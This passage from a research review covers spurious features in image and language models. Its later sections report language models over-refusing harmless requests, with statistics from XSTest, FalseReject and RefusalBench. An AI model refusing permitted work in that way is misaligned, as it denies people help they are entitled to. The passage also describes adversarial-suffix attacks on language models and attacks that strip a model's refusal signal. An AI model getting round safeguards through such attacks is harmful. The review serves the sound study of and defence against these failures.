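To test the prediction on images, Moayeri and colleagues used 20 public networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Ten were ResNet-18s and ten were ResNet-50s, and each architecture was trained with five l2 and five l-infinity perturbation budgets.

ImageNet-9 tests networks on photographs with swapped backgrounds. Its background gap is the accuracy a network loses when a background from the right class is replaced with a random one. Nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with l2 perturbations had a larger gap than the standard networks, but only five of the ten trained with l-infinity perturbations did. The gap was 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with the largest l2 budget, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. That increase is much larger than the difference between this standard ResNet-50 and the one Xiao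 and colleagues tested in 2020, which had a gap of about 7.3%.

For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's learned features and trained only a new last layer. They then compared accuracy on birds with matching and misleading backgrounds. This gap was larger than the corresponding standard network's for all ten l2-trained networks and six of the ten l-infinity-trained ones. On both datasets, the gap generally widened as the training budget increased.

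Lower overall accuracy could explain part of these results. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, less accurate ImageNet models also tended to have wider background gaps, and adversarial training costs a lot of accuracy. The standard ResNet-50 scored 75.8% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the adversarially trained versions scored:

| l2 budget | Accuracy (%) | l-infinity budget | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
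| 0.25 | 74.1 | 0.5/255 | 73.7 |
| 0.5 | 73.2 | 1/255 | 72.1 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 2/255 | 69.1 |
| 3 | 62.8 | 4/255 | 63.9 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 8/255 | 54.5 |

The two networks in each row are about equally accurate, but the l2-trained one generally relied more on backgrounds. Lower accuracy therefore can't explain this difference between the norms, which the theory predicts. Lower accuracy could still explain some of the increase in background reliance under both norms.

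A drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure of background reliance because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, it can also reflect confusion between similar classes. On Waterbirds, adversarial training may have removed fine details that distinguish the birds. If so, the new last layer would have had little to use except the background, since retraining it could not restore those details.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

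A more direct test is to damage one part of the picture and see how much accuracy falls. An earlier paper by Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, introduced RIVAL10, a dataset for this test. It has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, with hand-drawn outlines of the objects.

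The researchers added random noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths, and repeated each test ten times. If $a_{fg}$ is a network's accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ the average of the two, its relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}.$$

A network that scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object has an RFS of $0.2/0.6$, or about 0.33. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average accuracy, so the measure adjusts for differences in how well networks resist noise overall. A negative score means that noise on the background reduces accuracy more than noise on the object.

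ResNets with l2 adversarial training had the lowest RFS of any group, well below standard ResNets. Every network scored at least 90% on the unaltered test photographs, so low accuracy is a less likely explanation here than on ImageNet-9. The adversarially trained ResNets were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the background grey. Heat maps of the regions the networks used looked similar for all groups, so they did not show the difference.

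Moayeri and colleagues later applied the noise test to their 20 networks. RFS fell as the budget grew under both norms, although the RIVAL10 study had found that the budget made little difference. They also used Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks core regions in photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On this dataset, sensitivity to core regions fell with l2 training but not with l-infinity training. They suggest that the background is a weaker cue when there are 1,000 classes, many with similar scenery, so a small perturbation is enough to make it misleading. In their theory, this would mean that the spurious features have a smaller scale, but they did not measure the scale.

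### ObjectNet and ImageNet-C

If adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds, it should hurt performance more on photographs with new backgrounds than on those that are only noisy or blurred. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by comparing results on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other damage to the whole image, so objects keep their usual backgrounds.

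To allow for differences in ordinary accuracy, each network's accuracy on each new dataset was divided by its accuracy on ImageNet. For ImageNet-C the ratio was roughly the same for all the networks, but for ObjectNet it was lower after adversarial training.

This contrast supports the explanation, but ObjectNet's changes in rotation and viewpoint also alter how the object looks, so the extra loss need not come from the background. Dividing the accuracies also assumes that a weaker standard network's ObjectNet accuracy would fall in proportion to its ImageNet accuracy. If it falls by more than that, the ratio would drop without any increase in background reliance. A comparison with standard networks of the same ImageNet accuracy would be firmer evidence.

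The results extend to some other architectures. A wider ResNet-50 trained with the largest l2 budget had a background gap 50% larger than that of its standard counterpart, and five further designs, including VGG and DenseNet, also relied more on backgrounds after l2 adversarial training. All of these are convolutional networks from before 2020. The RIVAL10 study included vision transformers and CLIP but didn't adversarially train them, so it doesn't test whether such training affects them the same way.

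### Spurious cues that make attacks harder

A spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues added a colour cue to CIFAR-10 by raising all the values in one colour channel by 0.25. In the version with the strongest link between colour and class, they made 95% of the images from five classes redder and 95% of those from the other five greener, and gave the rest the opposite colour. They trained ResNet-18s on these images in the standard way, then attacked the networks on test images with the same link.

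Accuracy under attack increased with the strength of the link. The gain under attack was up to four times the gain on unattacked images. A cue based on brightness had the same effect. The colour shift of 0.25 is about eight times the 8/255 perturbation budget common on CIFAR-10, so an attacker with that budget can't erase it. The cue narrows ten classes to five, and the attacker has trouble making the network predict a class outside the correct five.

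They found a similar effect with natural backgrounds. They fine-tuned the adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9 objects with backgrounds either from the right class or from random ones, and tested each network on images with the same kind of background. Backgrounds from the right class raised accuracy both with and without an attack, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack.

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) found in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* that backgrounds affect classification more under attack. They gave groups of MNIST digits the same background colours and trained networks adversarially. The colours hardly affected ordinary accuracy, but under attack the networks mostly confused digits that shared a background. On CIFAR-10, they noticed that the cat images hardest to attack had white backgrounds. When they gave all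 1,000 test cats a white background, accuracy on them rose from 26.2% to 40.3% under attack, but only from 71.0% to 74.2% without an attack. Part of the gain may come from white pixels already being at the maximum value, so that an attacker can only darken them.

All these gains depend on what the attacker is allowed to change. An attacker who can recolour the picture can reverse the colour cue, and one who can replace the background is not limited to changing each pixel by 8/255. Such attackers can exploit the same cue that raised robust accuracy. High robust accuracy on data that preserves the shortcut may therefore overstate how secure the model is in use.

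### When l-infinity training reduces reliance on the spurious feature

Moayeri and colleagues found that some l-infinity-trained networks relied less on backgrounds than standard networks did, which their theory could not explain. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation using a model in which the standard classifier already uses the spurious feature.

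Each example has a core feature that always points to the correct class and a spurious feature that does so for a share $\zeta$ of the training examples. Both are noisy. Wang and colleagues describe how easy each feature is to classify by its separability,

$$m = \mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu,$$

where the two clusters of values are centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and have covariance $\Sigma$. Because the usual min-max problem is hard to analyse, they replace it with two stages. They fit a classifier to the original data, use it to perturb every training example once, and fit a new classifier to the perturbed examples. They then compare the two classifiers on unperturbed test data in which the spurious feature is no longer linked to the class.

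Perturbations in the l2 norm did not improve accuracy on this test. When the training data were moderately biased, l-infinity perturbations improved it across a wide range of separabilities. When the bias was severe, they improved accuracy if the core feature was easier to classify than the spurious feature, and reduced it if the spurious feature was easier.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose both features have centres at $\pm1$ and the spurious one points to the correct class 75% of the time. The average signal for the correct class is then 1 from the core feature and 0.5 from the spurious feature. An l-infinity attack of 0.1 lowers these to 0.9 and 0.4. The spurious feature loses a larger share of its signal, so the new classifier should rely on it less. If the spurious feature instead has centres at $\pm2$ and is right 95% of the time, the same attack lowers its average signal from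 1.8 to 1.7. That is a smaller share than the core feature loses, so the new classifier should rely on the spurious feature more.

Simulations with ordinary adversarial training gave the same pattern as the two-stage version, but they used linear classifiers and artificial data with only two dimensions. Wang and colleagues did not test photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable a bird and its background are. Their theory is consistent with the mixed l-infinity results on ResNets, but developers can't yet use it to predict what will happen with a particular dataset.

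### Whether robustness to perturbations survives on new data

The experiments so far measure how adversarial training affects accuracy on new data. A network may also lose its resistance to attack when the data change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *OODRobustBench* on 706 adversarially robust networks, 187 of them from other researchers.

For new data, they used four alternative test sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, including ObjectNet, and 15 kinds of image damage at five strengths. They attacked these images with the same norm and budget as in training. Separately, they attacked the original test images in six ways the networks had not trained against, such as larger perturbations, colour changes and small spatial distortions. The table gives the average fall in robust accuracy, in percentage points. The last two columns give the highest robust accuracy they predict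 for existing methods.

| Training | Fall on new data | Fall under new attacks | Ceiling on new data (%) | Ceiling under new attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 18 | 18 | 66 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 42 | 71 | 35 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 27 | 22 | 43 | 52 |

Under most changes to the data, robust accuracy on the original test set predicted robust accuracy on the new one, with a straight line explaining over 90% of the variation. According to the OODRobustBench website, this doesn't follow from the similar trend for ordinary accuracy, because ordinary and robust accuracy often move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy did not predict robust accuracy on new data. The trend for robust accuracy was weaker under some changes, including fog, noise and artistic renditions of the CIFAR-10 classes.

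More robust networks lost more percentage points of robustness on new data, which Li and colleagues describe as diminishing returns. In their main comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 network fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, and the least robust from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the most robust network kept a slightly larger share of its robustness, 63% compared with 58%.

The predicted ceilings come from extending each line to a network with 100% robust accuracy on the original test set. The best CIFAR-10 network was still almost 30 points short of that, so the predictions assume that the trend continues well beyond the evidence. The slopes do not depend on this assumption. For ImageNet photographs with added fog, robust accuracy rose by only about one point for every ten points gained on the original test set.

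Resistance to new attacks was harder to predict. Robust accuracy under one norm predicted robust accuracy under other norms and budgets fairly well, but it barely predicted resistance to some other attacks, such as spatial distortions. The six attacks did not include background replacement.

### Methods that aim at both kinds of robustness

Li and colleagues also looked for networks that performed better on new data than the trend predicted. Extra training data helped, whether real or generated, but most advanced augmentation methods did not. Among the architectures tested, adversarially trained vision transformers exceeded the trend by the most. This doesn't show that they rely less on backgrounds, since the score combines results from many kinds of change.

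The table shows how several training methods performed on CIFAR-10. PLAT and CARD-Deck are leading methods for handling corrupted images. VR is a defence against attacks not used in training. MSD+REx combines training on several attacks with a method meant to even out the loss across them. AS combines two large networks.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy, original data (%) | Ordinary accuracy, new data (%) | Robust accuracy, original data (%) | Robust accuracy, new data (%) |
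|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| VR | 72.9 | 56.4 | 48.9 | 31.4 |
| MSD+REx | 78.0 | 59.9 | 43.3 | 26.2 |
| AS | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 | 43.3 |

PLAT and CARD-Deck did well on new data but had almost no resistance to attack. AS came within about five points of their accuracy on new data and kept 43.3% accuracy when that data was attacked, so a method can do well on new data and also resist attack. However, AS used much larger networks than the other methods in the table, which may explain part of its advantage. None of these CIFAR-10 tests isolates a change of background.

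MSD+REx was designed to combine adversarial robustness with robustness to new backgrounds, but it did worse than ordinary adversarial training on all four measures. It evens out the loss across kinds of attack, which does not specifically discourage the network from relying on a misleading background. Li and colleagues suggest evening out the loss across groups of data instead. On Waterbirds, those groups could be the four pairings of bird and background, as in group DRO, with an attack applied to every image.

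## Narrow training data in language models

A sentence's topic, wording and format can be spurious features, as the background of an image can. Early evidence came from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise).

### Annotation artefacts

SNLI and MultiNLI are two large datasets for natural language inference. For each premise, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis that followed from it, one that contradicted it and one, labelled "neutral", that did neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than guessing, but it scored 67.0% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI. Always giving the most common label would score about 35%.

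The clues came from the workers' habits. They often added a word such as "no" or "never" to contradict a premise. They replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", to write a sentence that followed from the premise, and often added a reason or purpose to write a neutral one. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged the last two habits, because their example used "animals" and "outdoors" in the sentence that followed and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one.

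Models that saw both sentences also did better when these clues were present. Gururangan and colleagues tested three such models, and the best scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap may arise because examples with clues are also easier in other ways.

Deleting the easy examples can create new clues to the label. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in the other two classes and predicts those instead. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing such words across the classes.

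### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS, the test of shared-word shortcuts that Gokhale and colleagues later used. These two pairs have the same hypothesis:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No |

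A model that answers "yes" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis gets the first pair right and the second wrong. MultiNLI provides little signal against this rule, since 2,158 training examples support it and only 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify them correctly with a second shortcut based on negation.

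McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, then a leading language model, which scored about 84% on MultiNLI. On the HANS pairs where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would score 50%. BERT got none of the pairs right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. People recruited online also found HANS fairly hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no".

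The researchers then added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, increasing its size by about 8%. Most of the models did very well on HANS after this, and BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI did not fall. When they left some sentence types out of the added examples, the models improved on only some of the missing types. BERT scored zero on passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the added data, which still contained many passives whose hypothesis did not follow.

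### Sentence structure as a clue to the subject

Newer and much larger models can learn similar associations. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 facts drawn from Wikipedia. They gave each type of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, its own sentence structure, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. They then asked for the same facts using either the usual structure or one that belonged to another type of fact. The 13-billion-parameter model had these accuracies:

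| Wording | Usual structure (%) | Structure from another type of fact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94 | 40 |
| With synonyms | 93 | 42 |
| With antonyms | 93 | 56 |
| With random words of the same parts of speech | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrased with a different structure | 84 | 50 |

With the usual structure, replacing words with their opposites hardly affected accuracy, so the model made little use of what those words meant. If it had only memorised which names go together, changing the structure should not have mattered. The smaller models also lost 41–51 percentage points on the training wording. However, accuracy was low when the words were random, so structure alone was not enough.

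The design probably exaggerates the problem. Every sentence contained only an association between two things, so the structure was the model's only clue to which fact to supply. Part of the drop may have occurred because some questions had become ambiguous.

Shaib and colleagues also tested models on tasks from FlanV2, an instruction dataset that reuses fixed templates. They counted a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. When classifying the sentiment of short texts, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% on reworded versions of familiar templates and 48% on reworded versions of the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. Any model that is sensitive to wording would tend to do worse on templates it had already failed on, so these drops are weak evidence of a link between structure and subject. The researchers call their GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because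 they could not confirm that those models had trained on FlanV2.

Using sentence structures from unrelated tasks also changed how often OLMo-2-7B refused harmful requests. Refusals mostly fell with structures from one subject and mostly rose with those from another. Shaib and colleagues recommend training data with varied sentence structures within each subject, but they did not test this.

### How safety training can cause two kinds of error

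Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Suppose a safety-training set has 100 harmful requests, 95 of which contain an alarming word such as "kill", and 100 harmless ones, five of which contain such a word. A model that refuses only requests with alarming words would handle 190 of the 200 correctly. But it would refuse every harmless request that contains such a word, including one about how to kill a computer process, and answer every harmful request that doesn't. Adding more examples in the same proportions would not correct either error.

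*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for the first error with 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" It also includes 200 harmful questions for contrast, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. The table below refers to system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question.

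| Model | Harmless questions refused, fully or partly (%) | Harmful questions answered in full (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6 | 0 |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6 | 64.0 |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4 | 0.5 |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of 25 questions that placed an alarming phrase in a harmless setting, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft. Röttger and colleagues suggest that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in harmful requests during its safety training. They could not check this because the training data are not public.

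Mistral with a safety prompt made both errors. It refused to justify discrimination against some groups but justified it against others in nearly identical questions. Llama 2 had a perfect record on the harmful questions, but these mostly keep the alarming words of the harmless ones, so a model that refused on the words alone would also do well. Detecting the second error requires harmful requests in unfamiliar forms, such as those Shaib and colleagues used.

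### Over-refusal in newer models

XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between many newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six models on prompts from ten public test suites, describes the classic over-refusal suites as "close to saturated". But models still refuse harmless requests. In *FalseReject* (2025), eight models from 2024 refused an average of 12.1% of XSTest's harmless questions but 40.7% of a new, harder set, with rates on the new set ranging from 18.3% for a Mistral model to 84.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that Llama 2's refusals rose sharply on harmless prompts chosen to lie close to the boundary between answering and refusing, while DeepSeek-R1's were more stable.

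*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals when models were told to answer as people from particular social groups. These refusals fell in later generations of Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma 2, whose 9-billion-parameter version wrongly refused 13.2% of prompts in one task.

Refusal rates are still high in some specialist subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the prompts classed as benign and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%, though each figure comes from only 12 prompts, tried five times each. The refusals could reflect a deliberately cautious policy on biology, a reaction to particular words, or both, and it's impossible to tell which from the refusal rate alone. Across all the prompts, including those not classed as benign, Amazon Nova Pro refused between 0% and 86.7%, depending on how the prompts were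 framed.

### Counterfactually edited text

People can weaken a link between wording and label by editing each training example just enough to change its correct label. Given the premise that two children are eating pizza, changing the hypothesis from "The children are eating" to "The children are drinking" changes the label from entailment to contradiction. Across the original and edited examples, the unchanged words appear equally often with both labels, so they no longer predict either. This method changes a core feature and the label with it, unlike background swapping, which changes the spurious feature and keeps the label.

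However, some of those unchanged words may be core features too. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed this in a linear model. Suppose an example has two core features and one spurious feature. Each has an average of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent noise of variance 1. Least-squares training on unlimited data then gives these weights:

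| Features edited | First core feature | Second core feature | Spurious feature | Accuracy when the spurious feature becomes pure noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 87.6 |
| First core feature only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 84.1 |
| Both core features | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 92.1 |

Editing only the first core feature removes the shortcut, but it also teaches the model to ignore the second core feature. In this example, the result is worse than with no edits.

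Joshi and He found a similar effect in real text. They sorted edits to SNLI by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1,400 examples at a time. Each edited set had 700 original examples and 700 edited versions, all with the same type of edit. The table gives accuracy on three types of edited test example:

| Training data | Words replaced (%) | Words inserted (%) | Negation changed (%) |
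|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples only | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one type of edit helped on test examples of the same type but did worse than training on unedited data on the other two. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose when the researchers included more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples. Adding more edited examples from the existing collection was less useful. Edited data beat the same amount of unedited data only below about 2,000 examples, probably because people kept making the same kinds of edit.

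Those habits also strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. Contradiction was already the most common label for hypotheses with a negation, and the edited data made it even more common. Training on the edited data reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on test examples where a negation did not signal a contradiction.

*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) had also found that adding edited examples gave no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. The improvement from adding them was associated with a greater variety of word sequences, so more varied edits may work better. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model made larger changes to film reviews, and training on the changed reviews beat training on people's minimal edits in most tests on new kinds of text.

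### Adversarial training and model size

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied adversarial training in Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks involved classification, such as detecting spam. The attacks added a short string of text to an input to make the model misclassify it.

Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the success rate of one attack fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to below 20% against the largest. On spam, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about fifty times smaller.

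Howe and colleagues trained models adversarially in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacks, successful or not, to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more computing power in total, because each round used more.

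How well the protection carried over depended on how much the new attack differed from the one used in training:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, string at the end | Weaker, string at the end | Protection carried over at every model size |
| Random strings at the end | Strong, string at the end | Small models gained some protection, large ones little |
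| Strong, string at the end | Strong, string near the end | Large models kept most of their protection, small ones less |
| Strong, string at the end | Strong, string at the start | No model was reliably protected |

Every training attack put the adversarial string at the end of the input, so a model could learn to resist strings there without learning to resist them elsewhere. Position may have acted as a spurious feature, much as the camera angle did for robots. Howe and colleagues did not test this explanation by training on a mixture of positions. They ran the attack at the start of the input only once per model because it took a lot of compute.

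The study also compared the computing power that attackers and defenders need. At every model size, attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computing power. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so the defender might eventually gain the advantage, but only if the trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

Developers can also vary the refusals a model learns to give. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) argues that training on refusals with varied openings can weaken an attack that removes a model's internal signal for refusing. To reduce false refusals, *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changed which parts of a refusal, such as the statement of refusal and the reason for it, appeared in safety training. This made almost no difference to performance on six tests of general ability. Both papers vary the model's replies, so neither shows whether training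 on a wider range of attacks would protect a model against new ones.
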